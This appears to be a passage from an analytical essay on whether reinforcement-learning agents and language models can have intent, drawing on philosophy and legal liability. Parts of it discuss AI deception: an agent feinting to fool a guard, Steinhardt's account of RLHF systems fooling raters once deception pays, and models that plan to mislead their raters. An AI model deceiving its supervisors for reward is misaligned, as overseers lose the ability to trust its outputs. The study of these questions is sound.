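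A lookup table can also pass the test if its training has prepared it. Suppose a lamp shows whether reaching the exit earns a reward today, and the agent has trained with the lamp both on and off. Its table now has eight entries, and if each move carries a small penalty and standing still is an option, it can learn to feint only when the lamp is on. It has learned one habit for each lamp setting and still has no representation of being outside. Adams and Dickinson's rats had no such preparation, because they had never pressed the lever while disliking its food. Adjusting to a change in value is therefore good evidence of a goal only if the agent has not already learned how to respond to that kind of change. This is hard to ensure for a system with very broad training.

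### Guaranteeing the outcome

We can test whether an agent cares about an outcome by making the outcome less valuable and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. We can also leave the outcome's value unchanged and consider what the agent would do if it were going to get the outcome anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this second test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

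Ward and colleagues make this exact with *structural causal influence models*, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each diagram contains the agent's decision, events in the world, and the agent's *utility*, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Everything except the decision has a formula that calculates its value from its causes and some random factors. To guarantee an outcome, they replace its formula with the desired result and recalculate everything that depends on it. For what they call *subjective intention*, the diagram shows the world as the agent believes it to be.

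One of their examples is Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 10 to Bob, the loss of his garage −3, and the loss of Alice's car −2. Starting the fire is then worth 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| What is guaranteed | Value of starting the fire | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
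|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| The garage burns down | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 5 | −2 | No |

Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would also have no reason to start it if lightning were going to burn down the garage and spare the car, because he would still collect the insurance. He therefore intends to burn the garage as a means to the money, although he would rather keep it. But he would still want to start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is a side effect, however certain he is that it will happen. The law has a separate category, indirect intent, for side effects that are almost certain.

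In general, an outcome passes the test if

expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of an alternative policy, with the outcome fixed as the chosen policy would have made it

This inequality is not quite enough when an agent has several reasons for acting. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which Ward and colleagues built on, describes a man named Louis who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 50 by doing nothing and 100 by planting the bomb, so he would still plant it. The same is true of Sibella, so the inequality would imply that he intends neither death.

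Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by fixing outcomes in groups and looking for the smallest groups that remove the reason to act. Doing nothing is as good as planting the bomb only if both deaths are fixed, so Louis intends both. If Rufus's death were worth 100 and Sibella's nothing, fixing his death alone would be enough, and hers would be a side effect.

The two definitions disagree about which result the agent intends. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent that acts in order to affect something intends the best result it thinks possible. This works for a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer, even if the patient dies. The surgeon acted to affect whether the patient lived, and so intended the cure. The definition works less well when the best result is very unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but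 that it would be strange to say the buyer intends to win it.

Ward and colleagues found a worse problem with the older definition, which they illustrate with a program that recommends videos and benefits when people watch them. Suppose the best result for the program is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the older definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by holding outcomes fixed only in particular circumstances. Under their definition, the program intends the user to watch when its choice of video makes the difference, but not when the user is asleep. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision causes that outcome.

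Under both definitions, what someone intends depends on what the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem in which pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main line. The trolley will kill a man on the side track, but his body will stop it before it reaches five other people. If the model treats "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" as separate events, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, because only the impact stops the trolley. If the model has a single event for both, they intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single event is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the impact.

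The same problem arises for a planner in the guarded room. If the guard were guaranteed to go to the left door, the planner could dash through the right door immediately and get 1 instead of 0.9. It therefore intends the guard to go left, as a means of getting out. Whether it also intends the guard to believe something false depends on whether its model includes the guard's belief. If it does, the planner intends the false belief, because guaranteeing that belief would also make the dash safe. If its model includes only the fact that a step left is followed by a clear door on the right, the planner intends the door to be clear but does not intentionally deceive the guard. The subjective definition cannot be applied to the four-number table, because the table has no model of its own.

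These definitions don't fully capture the view behind them. On that view, an agent acts *because* of what it believes and wants, but the inequality only compares how good the options are by the agent's own standards. Before one of Adams's heavily trained rats learned to dislike the food, it wanted the pellets. If it still knew that the lever produced them, the inequality implies that it intended to get pellets, because not pressing would have been just as good had the pellets been guaranteed. Yet the later test indicates that neither the knowledge nor the desire was causing the rat to press. Davidson's climber raises the same difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that he had no alternative when his grip loosened, which gives the right answer but builds it into the description of the case. A test like Adams and Dickinson's, which checks what actually changes the behaviour, is still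 needed.

### Inferring intent from changes in behaviour

Nobody can directly observe what a neural network believes or wants, so Ward and colleagues gave a second definition, *behavioural intention*, that mentions neither. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, subject to the same rule about the smallest group. They prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one for an ideal agent, one that finds the best policy after every possible change to its environment and changes policy only to do better.

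For other agents, the answers can differ. Ward and colleagues warn that the definition may apply to any system that adapts, which covers "a very broad range of systems", and that it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. In the feint example, whether the Q-learner intended to move the guard depends on what counts as adapting. If the experimenter holds the guard at the left door, the frozen table keeps stepping left, so it did not intend to move the guard. But if the experimenter lets the Q-learner train again with the guard held there, it learns to dash for the right door. If retraining counts as adapting, the same Q-learner had intended to move the guard. The definition leaves this open because it requires only that some policy corresponds to each change in the environment. Anyone who wants intent to require a representation has to insist that the agent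 adapts before it receives any new reward.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to the CoinRun agents. The original agent ignored even a coin right in front of it, so they concluded that getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once a coin was within reach, so they judged that it did intend to get the coin. That behaviour is not conclusive evidence of intent, because an agent with a habit of moving towards visible coins would do the same.

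Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt that said the outcome had already happened. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help first. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. When they told it to get the user to say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple.

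The test gave the wrong result in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the outcome, the user knowing how to make C-4, was guaranteed, so a naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, like the man at the pump who does not know about the poison. Or it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4.

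The underlying problem is that a sentence that fixes an outcome in a prompt also gives the model new information, and may resemble text the model has learned to answer in a particular way. Ward and colleagues counted any change in the meaning of GPT-4's answer as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm a room, because it switches off if someone else has already warmed the room. A defender of the representational view would want to find what represents the outcome inside the model and show that changing it changes the behaviour.

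### Skilled habits

People do many things intentionally without deliberating. An experienced driver changes gear while talking, and a pianist plays a scale without thinking about each finger. If intent requires the agent to represent an outcome and act because of it, these skilled actions may seem unintentional. It would then be hard to argue that a program lacks intent because it doesn't deliberate.

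Proponents reply that a representation can guide behaviour without anyone consciously thinking about it. Their test is whether the person would stop if the outcome lost its value. A commuter who drives to the station without thinking about it does not set off on a public holiday. On Bratman's account, the commuter plans to get to work and changes gear as part of that plan, so the gear changes need no plan of their own. A frozen policy might play the same part in a larger system that plans, but in the guarded room the step to the left is not part of any larger plan.

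Defenders can also point out that practice makes people faster and more fluent without necessarily making them insensitive to results. One study reported that people who trained for three days to press keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who trained for one day did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training, including attempts to repeat that study. Even in rats, according to Bouton, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again.

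When people do something out of habit regardless of their current aim, they often say that they did not mean to do it. Nelson quotes a man who went to get his car out but stopped on the back porch to put on his boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. He put them on skilfully, and in the past he had presumably put them on in order to garden. But he had no such aim this time, and it would be odd to insist, just because the habit had once been useful, that he intended to dress for gardening.

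The hardest case for the view is a habit that still serves its purpose. When one of Adams's rats presses for its 500th pellet, it is hungry, likes the pellets and will eat the next one. If its pressing no longer depends on any of this, a defender of the view has to say that the rat is no longer pressing to get food, although it was when it pressed for its 100th. Only the way its brain produces the movement has changed. Ashton and Franklin, who compare model-free agents to people acting quickly and from habit, think such behaviour can still be intentional.

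## The case that behaviour or training history is enough for intent

There are two arguments for saying that the heavily trained rat still presses to get food. The first is based on its behaviour. In nearly every situation it meets, the rat acts like an animal that wants food and knows how to get it. The second is based on its history. The rat presses now because pressing brought food before. Both arguments extend to model-free programs, but they can give different answers. A program that matched a trained one by accident would behave the same way without having learned anything. A frozen policy in a changed environment still has its training history, but it may no longer act as if it has an aim.

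### Predicting by beliefs and desires

The best-known argument from behaviour is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do in *True Believers* (1981). From the *physical stance*, we work from what it is made of, which is how a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Chess players do this when they expect a program not to take a knight because it would lose a rook by doing so.

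Dennett claims that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On the representational view, we attribute intent only after finding an internal representation. Dennett instead starts with successful prediction and then interprets some of the system's internal states as representations. They count as representations because of their role in regulating its behaviour.

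An obvious objection to Dennett's strategy is that it works on everything. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this description gives us no predictions we didn't already have, since we knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour by tracking particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on how clever the observer is.

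Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by tracking particles alone, and argues that they would still miss something real. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have used other words or another telephone with the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't see what all these ways of placing the order have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, but whether it works is a matter of fact. This is why Dennett thinks that belief needs no deeper fact behind it.

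The same reply applies to the argument that attributing an aim to an agent adds nothing to a complete history of its rewards. Dennett considers a follower of Skinner who says that "she wants ice cream" is shorthand for a complicated history in which eating ice cream was rewarding. Even if that were true, it would not make the shorthand false, and Dennett says it would tell us very little about how her internal machinery regulates what she does.

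The intentional stance works fairly well at first in the guarded room. If we assume that the agent wants to get out and knows the guard follows its first step, we can predict the feint. But this is only one prediction about one situation, far short of predicting behaviour in quantity, and it fails if the policy is frozen and a new guard isn't fooled by the feint. Dennett accepts that the strategy breaks down in places even for people, such as when they deceive themselves. In such cases, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes.

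### Thermostats and lookup tables

The intentional stance also works on thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" the room is warm enough. Many philosophers take this as proof that something is wrong with the theory. Dennett accepts the comparison and asks how much a thermostat could believe. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that something is too high or too low.

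Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can spot shivering people, and enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until it could hardly do anything except heat this kind of room. By then, Dennett would say that it has beliefs about the room's temperature. He sees "no magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to a system that represents its surroundings, and he puts people much further along the same scale.

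The four-number table is at the thermostat's end of Dennett's range, because it would work just as well in the room where a floor sensor drops a shutter and there is nobody to deceive. So even on Dennett's generous view, the behaviour gives little support for saying that this agent deceives the guard. The support would be stronger for an agent that feinted only while the guard was looking and stopped once the guard had caught on, because that behaviour would suit far fewer rooms.

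In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block raised a different problem by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any test of conversation by looking up its replies, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence. A Q-learner with a table works similarly on a smaller scale, choosing actions by looking up stored values.

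One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Dennett noted that slightly widening a system's range of behaviour tends to make its design orders of magnitude more complex, so anything that copes with a wide range must be organised more compactly than a list. He suspected that brains use something like an internal language, but insisted that this was a guess about how brains work, not part of what it means to have beliefs. If he is right about complexity, rich and flexible behaviour is good evidence of representations. The two views will then usually have the same implications for complicated agents and differ mainly over simple ones, such as the feinting table.

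### The intention quotient

Dennett did not say how to measure whether behaviour fits an aim. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure for investigating accidents. Their example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. They compare what the car's policy did with the best and worst that any policy could have done to bring about the collision:

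intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability that the agent's policy brings about the event from the current state. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest such probabilities among the policies under consideration. An agent that does as much as possible to bring the event about scores 1, and one that does as much as possible to avoid it scores 0.

In the guarded room, a full feint always leads to escape, so P_max is 1. Stepping left and then walking into the guard never does, so P_min is 0. The dash succeeds half the time, so its quotient is (0.5 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.5. The feint's quotient is 1.

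The denominator, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the *scope of agency*, is the difference the agent could have made. If a collision had a probability of at least 0.90 and at most 0.92 whatever the car did, a quotient of 1 would mean almost nothing. So when they average the quotient over a sequence of events, they give more weight to moments when the agent could have made more difference.

They tested the method on a simulated car that could brake, accelerate or coast on a slippery road. A parked truck hid a pedestrian at a crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian. They decided in advance to treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, if the scope of agency averaged at least 0.5. In the collision itself, the car had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of agency of only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion.

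They then varied the scenario by changing how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the car's quotient rose to 0.86 with a scope of agency of 0.52, enough to count as evidence of intent. The quotient for a second driving policy ended at 0.14. For a third, it was still 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the result was inconclusive. In the original collision, the three policies had been almost impossible to tell apart.

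The method needs no access to the car's reasoning, which is useful to investigators but limits what they can conclude. Someone who intends an outcome has to believe that their actions will help bring it about. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they know nothing about the agent's beliefs, and they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intent. In a later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba adds that an agent acting at random might get a high score by chance. A low score can also mislead, because an agent that intends the outcome may have stopped training too early, have other goals to balance, or have trained in a slightly different environment.

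The guarded room is an extreme case of that last problem. The frozen feinting policy has a quotient of 1 with the original guard and 0 with the new guard, who sees through the feint, even though nothing inside the agent has changed. A person in that position would still be trying to escape, though by a method that no longer works.

The quotient can also be as high for a side effect as for the agent's aim. Suppose a bell rings whenever the agent's first move is a step left. The feint always rings the bell and a dash never does, so the feinting agent has a quotient of 1 for ringing the bell as well as for escaping. Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, would also get the highest score for destroying Alice's car. Changing the scenario can help if the change separates the side effect from the aim. If an experimenter rewires the bell to ring on a first step to the right, the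 agent still steps left, and its quotient for the bell falls to 0. Changing the weather and removing a truck may not separate the two for a driving policy, because a policy that only hurries might score high for hitting pedestrians in every scenario.

### What the agent would do if its actions had different effects

Rewiring the bell is close to the test that *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses to define an agent. A system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention rests on the same idea. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

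Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while choosing left gives it only 0.3. If the experimenters swap the cheese probabilities and let the mouse learn this, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that then switches to left is adapting to the consequences of its choices.

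The mouse would also switch if the ice made it slip three times out of four, so it responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues test which of these it cares about for its own sake by cutting each one off from its further effects. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, changing the ice would no longer change its choice, so the position is only a means. Changes to the cheese would still matter, so the cheese is the goal. This method gives the right answer about the bell in the guarded room, because the agent would learn the same policy however the bell was wired.

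The adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent has to come from learning, because a frozen policy does not adapt to anything. They conclude that a learned policy is in general not an agent, and that the agent is the whole system, including the training process. Similarly, if someone converted a heater into a cooler, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. So only the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an informal essay on the same approach, is less strict and includes learned policies in its list of goal-directed agents.

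Whether a system seems to be trying to influence people can also depend on where we draw its boundary. Some researchers worried that a program that recommends content might push users towards extreme views, because the clicks of users with such views are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, which would seem to remove its incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such models usually come from data about past users. If people had reacted differently to what they saw, the model would have been different, and so would the program's policy. The complete system, including the user model, therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people. In that sense its influence on them is directed at a goal, even though the program is never rewarded for changing an opinion.

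Actor-critic systems are a similar case. Kenton and colleagues describe the actor as adapting only to the critic's advice, while the critic adapts to the state and the reward because it has to predict them accurately. A diagram that shows only the critic as an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, which is plainly wrong. A simpler diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent avoids this mistake. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

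Their test thus depends only on what training *would* have produced in other circumstances. The argument from history claims that the agent's actual past explains what it does now, and their test doesn't require that.

### How learning gives a state its meaning

Dretske made that claim in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to know how the meaning of a thought could affect what someone does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the sound may have a meaning, but the glass breaks only because of the sound's pitch and loudness. If thoughts are brain states, it might seem that they move our limbs in the same way, through their electrical and chemical properties, and that their meaning has no effect.

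Dretske's answer begins with *indication*. An internal state indicates something if it occurs only when that thing is present, as smoke indicates fire. Indication alone causes nothing, but learning can make a state affect behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a bird has a visual state that indicates red pellets. The bird pecks at things, finds that red pellets taste good, and learns to peck when it is in that state. Learning connected the state to pecking because it indicated red pellets. From then on, Dretske says, the state has the function of indicating red pellets, and so it represents them. Unlike smoke, it can now be wrong, for instance when a red bead triggers it.

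*Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) distinguishes the *triggering cause* of an event from its *structuring cause*. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of doing something else. In a bird that has learned to peck in response to what it sees, events in the nervous system trigger each peck. What the bird's visual state indicates is a structuring cause, because it explains why that state leads to pecking. Meaning therefore explains behaviour through learning.

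On this account, even the four-number table might contain a representation. During training, the door on the right was always clear when the agent was in the state "one step to the left", so going right from that state earned a reward. The reward raised the stored value that now makes the agent go right. By Dretske's reasoning, the state has come to represent that the right door is clear. Dretske and defenders of the representational view both require the agent to use the state *because* of the information it carries. The defenders apply this requirement to what happens when the agent acts, while Dretske applies it to how the connection between state and action formed.

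The state coincided just as perfectly with the guard being on the left, and with the guard being wrong about where the agent was going. Training on reward could not separate these facts, so something else has to determine which of them the state represents. The clear door seems the best candidate, because it is what made going right lead to reward, and it would have done so even with a shutter in place of the guard. Even if we accept Dretske's account, the agent has something like a belief about a door, but no belief about the guard's mind.

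Critics also objected that Dretske explains the wrong thing. As *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) puts it, he shows why a type of state causes a type of movement, when people wanted to know how meaning contributes to each act. The bird's nervous system would produce the same peck on Monday whatever the pellets had tasted like the week before, if the wiring was the same. A defender can reply that the wiring is the same only because of how the pellets tasted. That explains well how the bird came to be as it is, but the representational view needs an account of what is guiding it now.

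### Learning that produces goals

Dretske's conditions require a system to respond selectively to its surroundings as a result of learning. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), thinks this is too easy to satisfy. He gives the example of AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which the program receives the correct answer after each attempt. AlexNet developed internal patterns that indicate pandas, and training connected these patterns to the output "panda" because they indicate pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it has no goal, and few people would call it an agent.

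Butlin points out that AlexNet's outputs do not affect which image it sees next, and that its training takes no account of anything beyond the current image. A reinforcement learner's action, by contrast, changes its situation, and its training credits the action with rewards that arrive later. The guarded-room agent, for instance, learned to step left because of what the step made possible. Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*, and proposes that something is an agent if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to instrumental value.

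Butlin does not require an agent to plan. He counts Q-learning and also *Monte Carlo control*, which records the total reward that followed each action and takes the average, without storing where any action led. But he excludes some of what people call reinforcement learning. A program that learns which of several levers pays best is generally not an agent for Butlin, because pulling one lever doesn't change what the program faces next. By the same reasoning, a guarded-room agent with a discount factor of 0, which could never learn to feint, would presumably not qualify.

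Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Butlin counts a frozen policy as an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But suppose someone records what the feinting agent does in each state and uses supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin concludes that this copy is not an agent, even though it behaves identically, because it was trained to match the recordings, not to get out.

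The two definitions and the intention quotient therefore give different results for the guarded room. The table assumes that the Q-learner has learned the feint but still chooses at random on one step in ten.

| | Intention quotient for escaping | Agent according to Kenton and colleagues? | Agent according to Butlin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, still learning | about 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen policy, original guard | 1 | No | Yes |
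| Frozen policy, new guard | 0 | No | Yes |
| Supervised copy, original guard | 1 | No | No |

The bottom row is the most awkward for the argument from history. Two programs could contain the same numbers and make the same moves, yet only one would be acting. Butlin accepts this. He also thinks that "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. He compares agency to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it, so a heart that stops has failed at something. In Butlin's view, learning can likewise set a standard that the whole system's behaviour meets or misses.

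The comparison is partly persuasive, since we say that a diseased heart is still for pumping blood. It explains why the frozen policy still seems to be trying to escape from the new guard, which the intention quotient can't explain. But a standard that comes from the past can still apply after the aim is gone, as it did for the man who put on his gardening jacket on his way to the car.

Dennett asked why the history must be a history of learning, since evolution or a designer could set up the same connections. One reply is that without this requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. Dretske's example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying on its own. He suggests that agents may also need some independence from what their designers knew, but leaves the question open.

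In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) concludes that reinforcement learners plausibly have *minimal agency*, which distinguishes things that act from things that don't. He also concludes that learners which search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. He does not claim that every reinforcement learner has intentions in the full sense. *Explaining Behavior* and Butlin's work therefore support attributing something less than intent to the feinting agent, while Ashton and Franklin go further.

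### Fast thinking and the test of failure

Ashton and Franklin's January 2025 paper starts from the popular division of human thought into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They compare model-free agents to System 1 and model-based agents to System 2. People do many things intentionally using System 1. A goalkeeper who dives for a penalty means to stop the ball, even though there is no time to compare the options. If people can act intentionally without planning at that moment, the lack of a planner doesn't show that a program has no intent.

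Ashton and Franklin recognise that this goes against the ordinary idea of intent, which suggests some effort to plan and an understanding of cause and effect. They also note that psychologists accept the division into two systems less widely than its popularity suggests. Even if we accept the division, the comparison can only remove an objection. Blinking is also fast and automatic, and usually nobody intends it, so the argument still needs a way to distinguish the goalkeeper's dive from a blink.

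Ashton and Franklin use a test of failure proposed by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. To find out whether someone intended an outcome, we ask whether their action would have failed if the outcome had not occurred. Bob's fire would have failed if his insurer had refused to pay, but not if the wind had changed and spared Alice's car. Like Ward and colleagues' definition, the test separates aims from side effects, but it does not require a diagram of what Bob believes.

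The test appeals to people who study reinforcement learning because a learner in training has something like a built-in measure of failure. If the guarded-room agent has learned that the right door is worth 1 and then finds it blocked, the error in its estimate is −1, and its estimate of the door's value falls. A bell that fails to ring causes no such change. We can therefore say that the episode failed by a standard that governs the agent's behaviour, whether or not anyone is watching.

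A frozen policy has no such measure. It can run into the new guard a thousand times without recording a failure. Ashton and Franklin accept this consequence and conclude that model-free agents are intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. Kenton and colleagues take a similar view of agency, and the learned policy alone does not pass their test either.

The conclusion has to be reconciled with Ashton and Franklin's own statement that a trained model-free agent can't predict what its actions will change. A goalkeeper dives without deliberating, but still expects the dive to put a hand in the ball's path, and wouldn't dive if the striker had already fallen over. The agent has no such expectation about the guard or the door. Davidson and Cano Córdoba and colleagues hold that intending an outcome requires expecting one's action to help bring it about. If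 that is right, the agent seems to lack intent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) applies the same standard to agency itself, defining an agent by its ability to model what would follow from different actions.

Including the training environment helps only partly. The larger system responds to consequences, because it tries actions and keeps those that lead to reward. But it finds out what an action does only after the agent has taken it, and the error it calculates is measured in reward. If, during training, the guard ignores the step left but then slips and leaves the right door clear anyway, the agent gets out, the error is 0, and by this measure nothing has failed. A footballer whose opponent slips in the same way can tell that the feint failed even though the run succeeded, but the agent has no separate standard for whether it fooled anyone. Duff's test can therefore support saying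 that the training system aims at escape, or at reward, but not that it aims to deceive, which is what a court would most want to know about.

Attributing the intent to the larger system also makes it harder to say whose intent it is, because the training environment includes a reward that a programmer chose and perhaps a simulated guard that the programmer wrote. Criminal law generally requires the intent to exist when the person acts. If a company buys a finished pricing program and runs it with learning switched off, the only system that passes Duff's test stopped running before the company owned the program.

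## The case for judging effects instead of intent

On the fourth view, a court can judge the conduct of the company that bought the pricing program without settling whether any system intended anything. The company chose to run the program and could have tested it first. If customers lose money, the court can ask what the company did to prevent that. This view is compatible with programs having intentions. Its supporters think the question may stay open for a long time, and that the people affected need protection in the meantime.

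### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) turn this into a general proposal in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depends on intention, people might escape it by handing a job to a program.

Ayres and Balkin would adapt two methods that courts already use when they can't tell what someone was thinking, or when the defendant is a company with no single mind. The first is to ascribe an intention, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the actual person intended. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the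 program took reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Anyone who replaces people with a program would have to meet any stricter standard that already applies to those people. For example, a firm that uses AI to do a trustee's job would still owe its clients the highest level of care.

A language model asked to list a politician's crimes may invent some. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether its designers tested it, filtered its output and warned its users.

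Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts consider a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone who made threats online understood that the threats would frighten people. Otherwise, people might avoid saying lawful things for fear of prosecution. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so they see no reason to protect it with a subjective test.

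This argument is convincing for the program, but less so for its developers, who may withdraw a useful product if they could be liable for anything it does. To address this, at least for copyright, Ayres and Balkin would protect companies that take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They cite a similar provision in a bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the need to prove intent when AI breaks securities law, but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

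### Deception without intent

Researchers who want to detect deception have their own reasons to define it without reference to intent. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a system trained on human feedback deceives if it ends up "fooling or manipulating the supervisor rather than doing the desired task" because this earns at least as much reward. His examples included chatbots that said they had no political opinions but often expressed some. People who rate answers may prefer an evasive answer to one they disagree with.

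The definition lets researchers predict when deception will pay. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. An honest answer gets 6, a deceptive one gets 6.5 if the rater doesn't notice and 1 if the rater does. If p is the probability of fooling the rater, deception earns more on average when

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6

which means when p is above about 0.91. Steinhardt concluded that serious deception might appear quite suddenly, once a system became good enough at it to pass that threshold.

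If we replace the supervisor in Steinhardt's definition with the guard, the feint in the guarded room also counts as deception. The guard is fooled, and the agent feints because feinting was rewarded. If a shutter replaces the guard, an agent with the same four numbers deceives nobody. So the definition still requires a mind, but in the victim rather than the agent.

The definition leaves out intent, which can matter for safety. It covers both a model with a rewarded habit of giving evasive answers and a model that plans how to mislead its raters. If the raters learn to spot evasive answers, the first model needs more training before it changes, but the second may immediately try something else.

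### Wrongs that depend on intent

Ashton and Franklin raised the main objection to this view, which is that some conduct, such as fraud or predatory business practices, is wrong only because of the intent behind it.

*Spoofing*, for example, is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, then cancels them before anyone can accept them. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so the US statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". If a program cannot have that intent, it cannot spoof under this definition, whatever it does to the market. But if legislators removed intent from the definition, they would also ban honest traders' cancellations.

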